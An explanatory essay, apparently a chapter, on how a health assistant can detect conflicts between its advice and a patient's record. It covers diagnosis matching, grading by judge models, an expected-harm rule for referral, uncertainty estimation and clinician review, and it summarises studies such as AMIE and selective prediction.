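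Hiding the diagnosis also makes it harder for the assistant to look up the right guidance. Bergamaschi and colleagues had one model choose up to five guidelines by title from a library of 354. It picked the right one for 97% of the treatment cases, where the condition was usually known or suspected, but for only 56% of the diagnosis cases.

A designer also has to decide beforehand how to interpret the ranking. If the documented diagnosis comes fourth on the model's list, that neither confirms it nor rules it out. Counting any appearance in the top five as agreement would produce few warnings, while requiring first place would produce many.

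### Deciding whether two diagnoses match

Software has to recognise that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" mean the same thing. In *A data and knowledge cross-level fusion-driven learning framework for detecting missing diagnosis*, language models that searched records for missing diagnoses often counted "pulmonary infection" and "pneumonia" as two separate findings.

One way to compare the two diagnoses is to give each a code from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-10). ICD-10 arranges its codes in a tree, with chapters such as "diseases of the respiratory system" that divide into groups of related diseases, single diseases and subtypes. Software can count the steps from one code up to the nearest shared branch and down to the other, and a small count suggests that the diagnoses are similar.

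Marcin, Werthmüller and colleagues (2026), in *Identification of diagnostic discrepancies as a quality assurance measure in emergency medicine*, compared the emergency diagnoses of 1,204 patients from four Swiss emergency departments with the diagnoses on record up to 14 days later. Emergency physicians judged that the two really differed in 101 cases, about 8%. In most of the other cases the diagnoses were identical, and in the rest the later one was more precise or was a complication nobody could have foreseen.

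When the researchers counted a distance of two or more steps as a discrepancy, the software caught all 101 real ones and wrongly flagged 162 other cases. Of those, 88 were only more precise diagnoses, 60 were complications, and 14 were the same diagnosis under different codes. With a cut-off of five steps, the software caught 90% of the real discrepancies and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest.

The test was easier than it looks because the researchers assumed that diagnoses hadn't changed for the 303 patients without documented follow-up, so the software had little chance of getting those wrong. Without these patients, the false alarms at two steps rise from 15% to about 20% of the matching cases. The physicians' judgements were also inconsistent, with agreement of 0.4 on a trial batch of 100 cases, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect.

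A bigger problem for patients is that distance on the tree doesn't measure medical importance. Type 1 and type 2 diabetes are close neighbours, at most four steps apart, so a cut-off of five would treat them as a match. Yet a patient with type 1 diabetes who doesn't get insulin can die. The step count can pick out pairs that need a closer look, but a judge model or a clinician then has to grade them by what they mean for the patient:

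| Grade | Diagnosis in the record | Assistant's diagnosis | Reason for the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Heart attack | Myocardial infarction | These are two names for one event. |
| More specific | Pneumonia | Pneumococcal pneumonia | The assistant has named the bacterium. |
| Compatible | Type 2 diabetes | Diabetic kidney disease | Diabetes can cause the kidney disease, and the patient can have both. |
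| Different, same treatment | Strained chest muscle | Costochondritis (inflamed rib cartilage) | Rest and simple painkillers suit both. |
| Incompatible | Type 2 diabetes | Type 1 diabetes | The patient has one or the other, and type 1 always needs insulin. |

Marcin and colleagues counted more precise diagnoses and unforeseeable complications as matches. That makes sense when the aim is to find doctors' mistakes, but a patient may still need to hear about these differences. If the record lists "heart failure" and the assistant suspects heart failure caused by a faulty valve, the more specific diagnosis could lead to an operation.

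### Listing the differences before judging them

A judge model that starts with a grade may then produce reasons to justify it. Bergamaschi and colleagues use a protocol that puts the facts before the grade. They used software to turn the *BMJ Best Practice* clinical reference into thousands of invented cases, each with a reference plan. A language model grades other models' plans against these reference plans.

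The grader summarises the reference plan and then the AI plan, noting in each the diagnosis, how urgently the patient needs care and where, the essential tests, the main treatments and any drugs to stop. It then writes a neutral list of the differences that matter, or "NONE". After finishing the list, it judges how serious the differences are, starting with dangerous errors, such as sending home a patient who needs emergency care, and working down to harmless variation. It is instructed to ignore differences in wording, equivalent drugs, and the order of the diagnoses if that order is harmless and the plan names and addresses the right one.

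The grader gave the same rating as physicians on 178 of 200 plans, or 89%. Since the physicians had rated 158 of the plans acceptable, a grader that approved everything would have scored 79%. The grader passed 13 of the 42 plans that the physicians found fault with. These results probably overstate the grader's accuracy, because the researchers had adjusted its instructions using the same 200 cases, and the physicians had seen an earlier version's rating before they gave their own. The researchers also tested whether the order of the inputs or the length of the plan affected the grades, but not whether listing the differences first improved them.

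Using this protocol on a patient's record raises a further problem, because the grader is told to treat the reference plan as correct and count any important difference against the AI. If a designer replaced the reference plan with the documented diagnosis, the grader would mark the assistant down for every error the assistant found in the record. The neutral list is still worth using. It can show what each diagnosis explains and leaves unexplained, and the grading can then depend on whether the two diagnoses would lead to different care.

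### Clues that give the diagnosis away

The main practical objection is that deleting the word "asthma" doesn't hide the diagnosis, because an inhaler on the medication list or an order for a breathing test still reveals it. Bergamaschi and colleagues used this link between drugs and diagnoses to make their invented patients realistic, requiring every current drug to match a recorded diagnosis, such as lisinopril for high blood pressure. They also used software to check that each case didn't reveal its answer.

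The software could also remove drugs and test orders. None of the studies described here measured how much this helps, but it should remove the most obvious clues to the existing diagnosis. Other clues may remain. A note may still mention that the patient "used the blue puffer twice this week", and a breathing test result shows that somebody ordered the test. Some clues are also weaker than they look, such as the beta-blocker, which could be for blood pressure or anxiety.

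Even if the software deleted every trace of the doctor's diagnosis, the model wouldn't be fully independent of the doctor. A doctor who suspects asthma asks about wheezing and pollen and writes down the answers, but may never ask whether the patient gets breathless lying flat, which would point towards a heart problem. The findings given to the model therefore already favour the hidden diagnosis.

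Hiding the medication list from the assistant can also lead to errors, because drugs cause symptoms and change test results. Without the list, the assistant might mistake a side effect for a new disease. A patient's response to treatment is also evidence. If an inhaler quickly relieves breathlessness, for example, asthma becomes more likely.

One compromise is to run the model twice, first without the drugs and test orders and then with them. If the documented diagnosis appears only in the second run, the designer knows that its support comes from the earlier doctor's decisions or from information about the drugs. The software could also replace a drug's name with its relevant side effects, such as "takes a medicine that can make ankles swell", though for some drugs the side effects are enough to identify them.

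### The invented patient with the asthma hidden

Suppose the 58-year-old's medication list contains an inhaler and amlodipine, a blood-pressure drug that can make ankles swell. For the first run, the software hides the asthma entry and both drugs. The model receives the patient's age, the breathlessness on the stairs, the swollen ankles and the raised BNP. It would probably list heart failure first, followed by a heart rhythm disturbance and kidney disease, and it might not list asthma at all.

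In the second run, the model's input includes the patient's drugs. Amlodipine could also explain the swollen ankles, which weakens the case for heart failure, but amlodipine doesn't explain the raised BNP. Asthma moves up the list, mainly because of the inhaler. A designer who compared the two lists would see that the support for asthma comes from a prescription, not from any finding in the record.

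The software then reveals the documented diagnosis. Asthma and heart failure are in different chapters of ICD-10, so the step count flags them. The grade is less obvious because a person can have both diseases. Grading them "compatible" for that reason would give the patient no warning, even though the two explanations for the breathlessness lead to different next steps, an inhaler review or a heart scan. The pair should be graded incompatible for that question, so the grading instructions should ask whether both diagnoses lead to the same care, not only whether both can be true.

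In a neutral list of differences, the assistant would note that its diagnosis is heart failure while the record's is asthma, that asthma alone doesn't explain the raised BNP, and that the record contains neither a breathing test nor a heart scan. The assistant can now use the asthma entry as evidence, since a doctor who examined the patient may have had good reasons for it. It would still advise seeing a doctor within days and asking about a heart scan, but it could also suggest asking what the asthma diagnosis was based on.

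But the grade doesn't show how urgent the question is. If the two diagnoses were rashes that need different creams, they would also count as incompatible, and a rule of referring every incompatible pair would send the patient to a doctor too.

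## The view that referral should follow expected harm

People who hold the expected-harm view base referral on how likely the assistant's advice is to be wrong, how much harm it would do if it were, and whether a clinician would catch the mistake. They treat a conflict with the patient's record as one sign among several that the advice may be wrong. Untreated heart failure can put a patient in hospital, while the wrong cream for a mild rash means a few weeks of itching. They would therefore refer the first patient readily and the second seldom, even if the advice conflicted just as sharply with both records.

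A rule based on disagreement alone also misses dangerous advice that agrees with the record. Suppose a patient with acid reflux on the problem list reports new, heavy chest pain, and the assistant suggests an antacid. The suggestion fits the record, so a consistency check would not flag it. But the pain could be a heart attack, and even a small chance of that justifies urgent care.

### The referral threshold

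The view can be written as a rule with four quantities:

- *p* is the probability that the advice is wrong.
- *L* is the harm if the patient follows wrong advice.
- *e* is the chance that a clinician's review catches the error in time to prevent the harm.
- *c* is the cost of the referral, including the clinician's time, the patient's time and money, and any needless worry or tests.

*L* and *c* must be in the same unit. The simplest choice is to set *c* to 1, so that *L* = 50 means the harm is as bad as 50 unnecessary referrals.

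If nobody reviews the advice, the expected cost is *pL*. With a referral, the patient pays *c* for certain and still suffers the harm if the advice is wrong and the reviewer misses it, which gives *c* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L*. Referral is the cheaper option when

*c* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L* < *pL*, which simplifies to *p* > *c*/(*eL*).

The right-hand side is the referral threshold, the probability of error above which referral is worthwhile. It falls as the possible harm grows, and it rises if reviewers often miss the error.

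*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives nearly the same rule for AI systems that can either act or hand a decision to a person. Under its rule, the system should hand over the decision when its chance of error exceeds the cost of review divided by the cost of an error. This is the formula above with *e* = 1, because the paper defines the human's answer as correct. A medical version needs *e* because doctors sometimes miss things.

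### How a flag changes the probability

A designer can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a flag from the consistency check should change *p*. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of an assistant's suggestions are wrong, and that the check flags 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 suggestions, 50 are wrong and 950 are sound. The check flags 40 of the wrong ones and 95 of the sound ones, so 40 of the 135 flagged suggestions are wrong, or about 30%. Of the 865 suggestions without a flag, 10 are wrong, or about 1.2%.

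With *c* = 1 and *e* = 0.7, the rule gives these results for three levels of harm:

| Harm if the advice is wrong | Threshold | Flagged (*p* about 30%) | Not flagged (*p* about 1.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor (*L* = 3) | 48% | No referral | No referral |
| Serious (*L* = 50) | 2.9% | Referral | No referral |
| Very grave (*L* = 200) | 0.7% | Referral | Referral |

The check changes the decision only for serious matters, the middle row. With or without it, nobody gets a referral for minor matters and everybody gets one for very grave ones. For serious matters, the 5% starting probability exceeds the 2.9% threshold for referral, so without the check all 1,000 patients would see a clinician. Those visits would add 1,000 to the total loss, and the 15 errors that reviewers missed would add 750. With the check, only 135 patients get a referral. More errors go undetected, 22 instead of 15, but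 the total loss falls from 1,750 to 1,235.

The 80% and 10% must describe how often the check flags wrong advice, not how often it spots a mismatch with the record, so VeriFact's agreement with clinicians can't be used for either figure. Measuring the two rates requires finding out what was actually wrong with each patient.

Further evidence can update *p* again. A 5% chance of error is odds of 1 to 19. A flag is eight times as common for wrong advice as for sound advice, so it raises the odds to 8 to 19. A second, equally strong flag would raise them to 64 to 19, or a 77% chance of error. Multiplying the odds again is valid only if the two flags are independent once you know whether the advice is right. If both come from the same language model reading the same incomplete note, the second adds much less.

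The formula also assumes that a review never turns sound advice into bad advice. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) drops that assumption for a small language model that can pass its task to a larger one. The larger model starts from scratch and answers correctly with probability *q*. In the notation used here, the small model should pass on the task when *p* > (1 − *q*) + *c*/*L*. If *q* is 90% and *L* is 50, the threshold is 12% instead of 2.9%.

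A clinician who sees the assistant's advice should do less damage than a reviewer who ignores it, but even a little damage matters in grave cases. If reviewers spoiled 1% of sound suggestions, and each spoiled suggestion did as much harm as an uncaught error, the threshold for *L* = 200 would rise from 0.7% to 2.1%. The rule would then no longer refer the very grave case that has no flag.

The assistant already advises the 58-year-old with breathlessness to see a doctor, but the patient may trust the asthma entry and stay at home. The same rule applies to staying at home if *p* is the chance that asthma does not fully explain the breathlessness. With *L* = 50, a one in ten chance of heart failure would be more than three times the threshold, so the visit would be justified even without a precise estimate.

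### Estimating the chance of error from the assistant's answers

So far every suggestion has started with the same 5% chance of being wrong, but an assistant is more likely to be wrong about some questions than others. Researchers have tried several ways to estimate this chance separately for each answer.

One method is to ask the same question many times and see how much the answers vary. The software first groups answers with the same meaning, because counting different wordings as different answers would exaggerate the variation. It then calculates the semantic entropy, −Σ *pⱼ* log₂ *pⱼ*, where *pⱼ* is the share of answers in group *j*. If all ten answers to the 58-year-old's question meant heart failure, the entropy would be 0. If eight meant heart failure and two meant asthma, it would be 0.72, and an even split between the two would give 1. *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating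 Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (2026) describes a system that does this for lists of possible diagnoses and marks a case for extra review if the entropy exceeds a set limit.

Entropy measures how much the answers vary. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) notes that entropy doesn't by itself show whether a diagnosis is correct. To turn it into a value for *p*, a designer has to look at past cases with similar entropy and calculate the share of answers that were wrong. A score is calibrated if the stated chances of error match the actual error rates, so that about 5% of the suggestions with a stated 5% chance of error are wrong.

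Calibration is different from discrimination, which is how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. Testoni and Calixto (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, tested both using ten open models on 1,810 exam-style questions from eleven clinical specialties. Semantic entropy did best overall, but its performance varied by specialty and question type. With the smallest model, the entropy scores discriminated best of all but were among the worst calibrated. Such scores could rank patients for review but couldn't be used directly in the formula.

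Patients also reveal their symptoms gradually, which exam questions don't reproduce. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 ways of estimating confidence while giving two models between 1% and 100% of each case. No method was consistently reliable. One method, which used the probabilities of the model's next words, separated right from wrong diagnoses fairly well on licensing-exam cases, scoring 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the same model, it scored 0.50 on invented consultations.

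Ren and colleagues give an example of how word probabilities can mislead. A model incorrectly diagnosed "anticholinergic toxicity", a kind of drug poisoning, and generated the term in five fragments. It gave the first fragment, "Ant", a very low probability, but the other four were almost certain to follow "Ant", so the average probability was 75%. Repeated sampling has a different weakness, because a model that is biased towards common diseases can keep giving the same wrong answer.

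Their own method, MedConf, bases its confidence on the evidence for the diagnosis. In one example, a patient reports stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, and the model suggests appendicitis. The software retrieves medical texts on appendicitis, and the model turns them into a list of expected symptoms, each graded by importance. The model then marks each symptom as supported by what the patient said, contradicted by it, or missing. Several important symptoms are missing, so it gives a confidence of only 30 out of 100. On the invented consultations, MedConf scored 0.13 higher on the same scale than the average of the 27 other methods at separating right from wrong diagnoses. The assistant can also use the list of missing symptoms to decide what to ask next.

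Comparing answers from two different models, instead of repeated answers from one, may still do little to identify errors. Siam, Hossain Faruk and colleagues (2025), in *Fusion-Augmented Large Language Models*, gave 234 chest X-rays to a GPT-4 model and a Claude model, both now old. Claude was right on 76.9% and GPT-4 on 62.8%. They agreed on 170 X-rays and were right on 77.6% of those, barely above Claude's overall accuracy. The totals also imply that Claude was right on 48 of the 64 X-rays where the two disagreed, or 75%. Claude's error rate was therefore about 22% when the models agreed and 25% when they disagreed, a difference that would rarely change a referral.

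Those models were poor at the task, and a program that answered "no disease" every time would have scored 84%. In a second test on 50 cases, the models' agreed answers were 91.3% accurate, but the models had also been given clinical notes that the researchers wrote from the answer labels. Better models might well make disagreement more informative, but a designer would have to measure whether they do.

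The estimates can also be worse for some patients than for others. *Calibrated?* (2026) reports that mentioning a patient's sexual orientation or religion can distort the accuracy and confidence of a model's medical answers. A threshold tuned on the average patient could then lead to too few referrals for one group and too many for another.

### Letting the model decide when to refer

An assistant could decide for itself when to call in a person, instead of using the formula. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's results suggest that the threshold would then be arbitrary. They had eight models make predictions about hotel bookings, loans, toxic comments and film preferences, then choose whether to act on each prediction or pass the decision to a human. They also told the models how accurate such predictions usually were, which let them find the accuracy at which each model handed over half its decisions.

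That point was about 53% accuracy for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. Llama 3.3 70B handed over so readily that its fitted point lay above 100%. Neither a model's size nor its maker predicted the result. Without the accuracy figure, the models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the comparisons.

Instructions helped in some conditions. When the researchers weighted an error four times as heavily as a handover, GPT-5-mini initially made the right choice 65% of the time. Telling it the ratio and letting it reason for longer raised this to 87%. A small Qwen model that the researchers trained to do the calculation explicitly made almost no mistakes when it had the accuracy figure. Without that figure, the model made one up and its score fell to about 84%, so getting a trustworthy *p* is harder than teaching the arithmetic.

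Shaikh reaches a similar conclusion mathematically, showing that the avoidable loss from a handover rule depends on how well its estimates match reality, so better calibration helps more than a cleverer rule. Confident but wrong estimates do the most damage. An assistant that reports a 1% chance of error when the true figure is 5% would fail to refer a serious matter with *L* = 50, and adjusting the formula would not reveal the problem.

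### Withholding doubtful answers

Selective prediction is an older and simpler way to use an uncertainty score. The software answers when the score is good enough and otherwise abstains. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow's 1970 work on how best to balance the drawbacks of mistakes against those of declining to answer.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines coverage as the share of questions a system answers, and selective risk as the average loss on those answers. In the example of 1,000 suggestions, answering everything gives 100% coverage and a 5% error rate. Withholding the flagged suggestions lowers coverage to 86.5% and the error rate to 1.2%. Plotting these pairs for every cut-off produces a risk-coverage curve, which a designer can use to choose the highest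 coverage that keeps risk under a limit.

A better selector can sometimes cut risk sharply with little loss of coverage. *Claim-Selective Certification for High-Risk Medical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies selection to individual claims in medical answers that a model writes from retrieved documents. A simple cut-off kept 98.7% of the critical claims, and 4.2% of those kept lacked support. A fuller set of rules kept 96.2%, of which 1.0% lacked support. These figures come from the data the developers used for tuning, and they measure support in the documents rather than harm.

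An ordinary error rate counts every mistake equally, so a system that is wrong about a few heart attacks could still meet a 1% limit if it is right about thousands of colds. The expected-harm rule avoids this by setting a lower threshold for referral where the harm is greater.

Language models are also reluctant to abstain. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) gave models medical multiple-choice questions in four versions: with and without an option to abstain, and with and without a key fact. Adding the option generally increased the models' uncertainty much more than removing the fact did. Larger models and more elaborate prompts helped little. A designer should therefore offer "I can't tell from this" as an explicit answer. The small effect of removing the fact is worrying because patients often leave out key facts.

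Abstaining may also affect the clinician who takes over. Most simulations assume that when an AI withholds its answer, the doctor decides as if there were no AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 US clinicians, who read cases of hospital patients with acute breathing failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, several of these or none. Every clinician judged three cases alone and then six with an AI. Half the clinicians saw all the AI's predictions. For the others, the AI withheld its wrong predictions and a few correct ones, and displayed a message that it "defers to you". The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to withhold, so the selection was close to the best possible.

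On the conditions that the AI had got wrong, the results were:

| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| With wrong AI predictions | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| With those predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated the increase in unneeded treatments but not the increase in missed ones. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians may have taken the lack of a prediction as a sign that the disease was absent. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had, though the study was too small to test that difference.

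This gives a rough idea of *e*. Clinicians working alone gave 69% of the needed treatments, close to the 0.7 in the worked example, and 58% after the AI abstained. With *L* = 50, that drop would raise the threshold only from 2.9% to 3.4%. But the drop also means more patients come to harm after a referral, so a referral should include the reason for it and the evidence on each side.

### Choosing who should take over

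A low-confidence answer is worth handing over only if someone else is likely to do better. Learning to defer is a method that trains software to make this comparison for each case. The training data contain answers to the same cases from the software and from the person it might defer to, so the software can learn where each tends to be wrong.

*L2D-Clinical* (2026) studies the choice between a small specialised language model and a large general one for classifying sentences from clinical text. In one task the small model was more accurate, but passing selected sentences to the large one still improved the results. For a health assistant, the equivalent would be learning which questions a pharmacist, a family doctor or a cardiologist answers better than the AI. This would mean estimating *e* separately for each question and reviewer, which would need many cases that both the assistant and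 the clinicians had answered.

A model can also learn when to hand over. *DoC* (2026) presents a model that listens to a clinician-led conversation and chooses after each exchange whether to wait or commit to a diagnosis. After it commits, its predictions must stay correct as the conversation continues.

In an early attempt to choose patients for second opinions, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018) trained a model on medical images to predict which cases experts would disagree on (*Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*). This worked better than training a model to diagnose and then estimating uncertainty from its answers. Disagreement between experts is a reasonable sign that a second doctor would add something, but it misses cases where experts agree and are wrong.

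### What the assistant can do about a disagreement

Sending every patient above the threshold to the same place would waste much of the advantage of calculating it. An assistant connected to the record has at least five possible actions:

| Action | When it fits | For the 58-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the patient a question | A missing fact could settle the matter | "Does it get worse when you lie flat?" |
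| Ask for a correction to the record | An entry looks outdated or mistaken | Ask the practice to check whether anyone confirmed the asthma |
| Contact the treating clinician | The reason for a decision may be missing from the notes | Ask the doctor who prescribed the inhaler what it was for |
| Seek a second opinion | The stakes are high and the treating clinician may share the error | Ask for another doctor's view if the first dismisses the BNP result |
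| Seek urgent care | Harm could occur before an ordinary appointment | Go at once if breathlessness starts at rest |

Each action has its own cost *c* and its own chance *e* of catching the error, so the best choice has the lowest *c* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L*. Suppose *p* is 30%, the treating doctor costs 1 and catches 70% of errors, and a second opinion costs 5 and catches 85%. If *L* is 50, the treating doctor is the better choice, with an expected cost of 5.5 against 7.25 for the second opinion. If *L* is 200, the second opinion is better, with an expected cost of 14 against 19. The two expected costs are equal when *L* is about 89.

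*e* also depends on how soon the patient can be seen. The best cardiologist in the country has an *e* of nearly zero for a heart attack if the appointment is in three weeks, so urgent care can be the right choice even when the doctor there knows less about the patient.

Current models don't reliably choose the right time to request more information, even though asking a question takes very little effort and is therefore an attractive first step. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) tested three models on 50 invented patients, each presented at four stages of completeness. In each of the 200 situations, the model had to give a diagnosis, request one more fact or pass the case to a clinician. The models' choices differed in 137 of them. Even when given all the evidence, Qwen 3.8 27B requested more in half the cases, while Gemini 3.7 Flash gave a diagnosis in 92%.

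Yang and Wu also compared the facts that Qwen chose to ask for with facts picked at random. Qwen gave a diagnosis 68% of the time after receiving a fact it had asked for and 57% of the time after a random one, although that difference could be due to chance. When it gave a diagnosis, it was right about equally often, 65% of the time after a fact it had asked for and 67% after a random one. The extra information may have made the model more likely to answer without making its answers more reliable.

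Giving Qwen three options instead of two also lost some correct diagnoses. When it could only diagnose or abstain, it gave 32 wrong diagnoses and 105 right ones. The three-way choice turned 14 of the wrong ones into a correct diagnosis or a referral, but lost 43 of the right ones. Yang and Wu can't say which policy was better, because their data list the correct diagnosis for each patient but not the correct action. The harm values in the referral rule would provide a way to score the actions.

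### Telling a patient who is already on treatment

The message matters most when the patient is already taking medicine for the documented diagnosis. A patient who reads "this may not be asthma" could stop using the inhaler. If the patient does have asthma, the warning has then caused harm, and *c* should include that possible harm.

For the 58-year-old, the message might read:

> Your record lists asthma, but asthma alone doesn't explain your raised BNP, and your ankles are swollen too. You may have a heart problem as well as asthma, or instead of it. Please call your doctor's office today and ask to be seen within a few days. Keep taking your inhaler and your amlodipine as prescribed until you speak to them. Ask what the asthma diagnosis was based on and whether you need a heart scan. Call 911 if you become breathless at rest, have chest pain or faint.

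This wording names the finding that caused the concern, so the doctor can check it quickly. It gives a time limit because a patient told only to "talk to your doctor" might wait until next year's check-up. It also does more than state that the assistant is unsure. If trained clinicians can mistake the absence of an AI warning for reassurance, patients probably can too.

The advice to keep taking a medicine needs exceptions. A patient whose face swells after a new tablet needs emergency care and shouldn't take the next dose. If the allergy list conflicts with a prescription the patient hasn't started, it is usually safer to call the pharmacist before the first dose. Clinicians should write these exceptions in advance so the assistant doesn't have to work them out during the conversation.

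### If nobody knows the numbers

The obvious objection is that *p*, *L* and *e* are guesses, and that a formula makes them look more scientific than they are. For example, nobody has shown that the 5% starting probability is right for today's assistants. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) describes a test on more than 2,400 real hospital cases in which clinicians diagnosed 88 to 93% correctly and the best model scored 16 to 25 percentage points lower, which implies an error rate of at least 23%. However, the models in that test are now old, and hospital diagnosis is harder than most of what patients ask a chatbot.

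One reply is to try different numbers and see which decisions change. Here the check still flags 80% of wrong and 10% of sound suggestions, and *e* is still 0.7:

| Suggestions that are wrong | *p* with a flag | *p* without a flag | Refer if minor (*L* = 3) | Refer if serious (*L* = 50) | Refer if very grave (*L* = 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.5% | 0.2% | Nobody | Flagged only | Flagged only |
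| 5% | 30% | 1.2% | Nobody | Flagged only | Everybody |
| 25% | 73% | 6.9% | Flagged only | Everybody | Everybody |

A flagged serious suggestion gets a referral in every row, so a designer can adopt that part of the rule without resolving the disagreement over *p*. Whether to refer an unflagged suggestion depends much more on *p*. At a 25% error rate, a clinician has to see every serious suggestion, so the check no longer saves any work on them.

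Defenders of the rule also point out that the simpler alternatives rely on unstated guesses about *L*, while writing *L* down at least lets others argue with it. For example, referring every flagged suggestion and no others assumes that *p* always crosses the threshold with a flag and never without one. With the original numbers, that is correct only if every possible error is between about 5 and 120 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, and few people would defend that range for both a rash and a heart attack.

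Clinicians could make *L* easier to estimate by sorting kinds of advice into a few broad bands beforehand, instead of having the assistant invent a number for each patient. People will still disagree about the bands and about *c*. An extra visit may take up an afternoon for an insured patient but cost an uninsured one a week's wages. If many patients get referrals at once, each new referral also delays someone else's appointment.

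The developer can improve *p* and *e* by recording what happens after each referral, but these records alone would be biased. Nobody follows up the suggestions that the check doesn't flag, so its misses go unnoticed. A clinician would also have to review a random sample of unflagged suggestions.

For very grave matters, reviewers would have to check about 420 similar suggestions without finding an error to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below the 0.7% threshold. Until a developer has this evidence, the rule itself favours sending every suggestion about a very grave matter to a clinician.

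## The view that a clinician should review every suggestion

Some people think a clinician should approve every suggestion, serious or not, before the patient sees it. Their main argument is that nobody notices when an automatic trigger fails. In the worked example, the check left 10 of the 50 wrong suggestions unflagged, and the patients who received them had no reason to seek help. If a clinician had reviewed every suggestion, someone qualified would at least have seen those 10.

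Supporters of this view also want a named person to be accountable for the advice. A physician who approves a dangerous plan can face a complaint, a lawsuit or the loss of a licence, and the patient knows whom to ask about it. A chatbot has no licence, and its maker usually tells users that it isn't for diagnosis.

A clinician can also find out things that are in neither the record nor the conversation. A doctor who saw the 58-year-old could listen to the lungs, press a thumb into the swollen ankles and ask whether the breathlessness gets worse when the patient lies flat. But this is an argument for a visit, because a doctor who only approves text on a screen can't examine the patient either.

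### An assistant that waits for approval

Google has tested a system built on this view. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, describe a version of AMIE, Google's experimental AI for diagnostic conversations, that interviews the patient but leaves the diagnosis and plan to a physician. It works in five steps:

1. The AI asks about symptoms and medical history until it has enough for a first list of possible diagnoses.
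2. It asks further questions to tell those diagnoses apart, without naming them to the patient.
3. It summarises what the patient has told it, invites corrections, and explains that a physician will receive the transcript.
4. It writes a note with the patient's account, any measurements, the likely diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient.
5. The physician reads the note beside the full transcript, edits it, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

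During the interview, a separate program screens each reply before the patient sees it. If it finds individual medical advice, meaning a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to that patient, it rewrites the reply up to three times. When one patient asked whether the problem could be cancer, the AI answered that it couldn't discuss specific possibilities.

The physician can review the interview later instead of being present for it. Other companies involve the clinician sooner. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from the health company Alan. A general practitioner must rate Mo's replies within 15 minutes and can edit them or take over the conversation. At K Health, an online clinic, a clinician reads the chatbot's interview and then deals with the patient directly.

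In the test of AMIE, actors played patients in 60 invented cases by text chat. Each case ran three times, once with the AI, once with a physician in the early years of independent practice, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians also had to withhold advice and write a note and a draft message. Experienced physicians then reviewed all the cases without knowing who had done each interview, and a separate panel of physicians graded the results. Software scored whether the first diagnosis was correct.

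| | AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Listed warning symptoms covered | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Message approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |
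| Panel approved of the reviewer's decision | 50.0% | 40.0% | 28.3% |

AMIE did best on most measures, but we can learn little from the comparison about how good these clinicians are at their normal work. They had no training in interviewing patients by text while withholding advice, and Vedadi and colleagues, who work for Google's parent company, warn against judging them by these results. Another important difference from a connected assistant's work is that the reviewers could compare the note with the conversation but had no years-old problem list to compare it with.

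### Whether reviewers catch the mistakes

The last two rows of the table weaken the case for having a clinician review every suggestion. The reviewers' edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. In 43.3% of AMIE's cases, the panel thought the reviewer had not edited the patient's message appropriately.

Several factors partly excuse the reviewers. AMIE's diagnoses were already good, which left more room to make them worse than to improve them, and edits to the early-career physicians' diagnoses helped in 12 cases. The reviewers had no training in the task, and they and the panel may have disagreed about what counted as good care. The reviewers also did useful work that a diagnosis score wouldn't reflect. They often added a more urgent level of care and consistently corrected details that the AI had made up or got wrong. In one case, AMIE had missed the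 patient's pain in the upper right of the abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely.

The reviewers also didn't know which notes came from an AI. In practice they would know, and they might trust the AI too much. This is called automation bias, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes two forms of it in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). A clinician may follow wrong advice, or may fail to act because the software gave no prompt. The FDA adds that the bias is worse when a decision is urgent, because the clinician has less time to consider anything else.

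In Jabbour and colleagues' randomised study, wrong AI predictions reduced the share of clinicians' treatment decisions that were correct from 62% to 50%. The clinicians were choosing treatments with an AI's help rather than approving a chatbot's messages, but a reviewer faces much the same temptation to accept the AI's answer.

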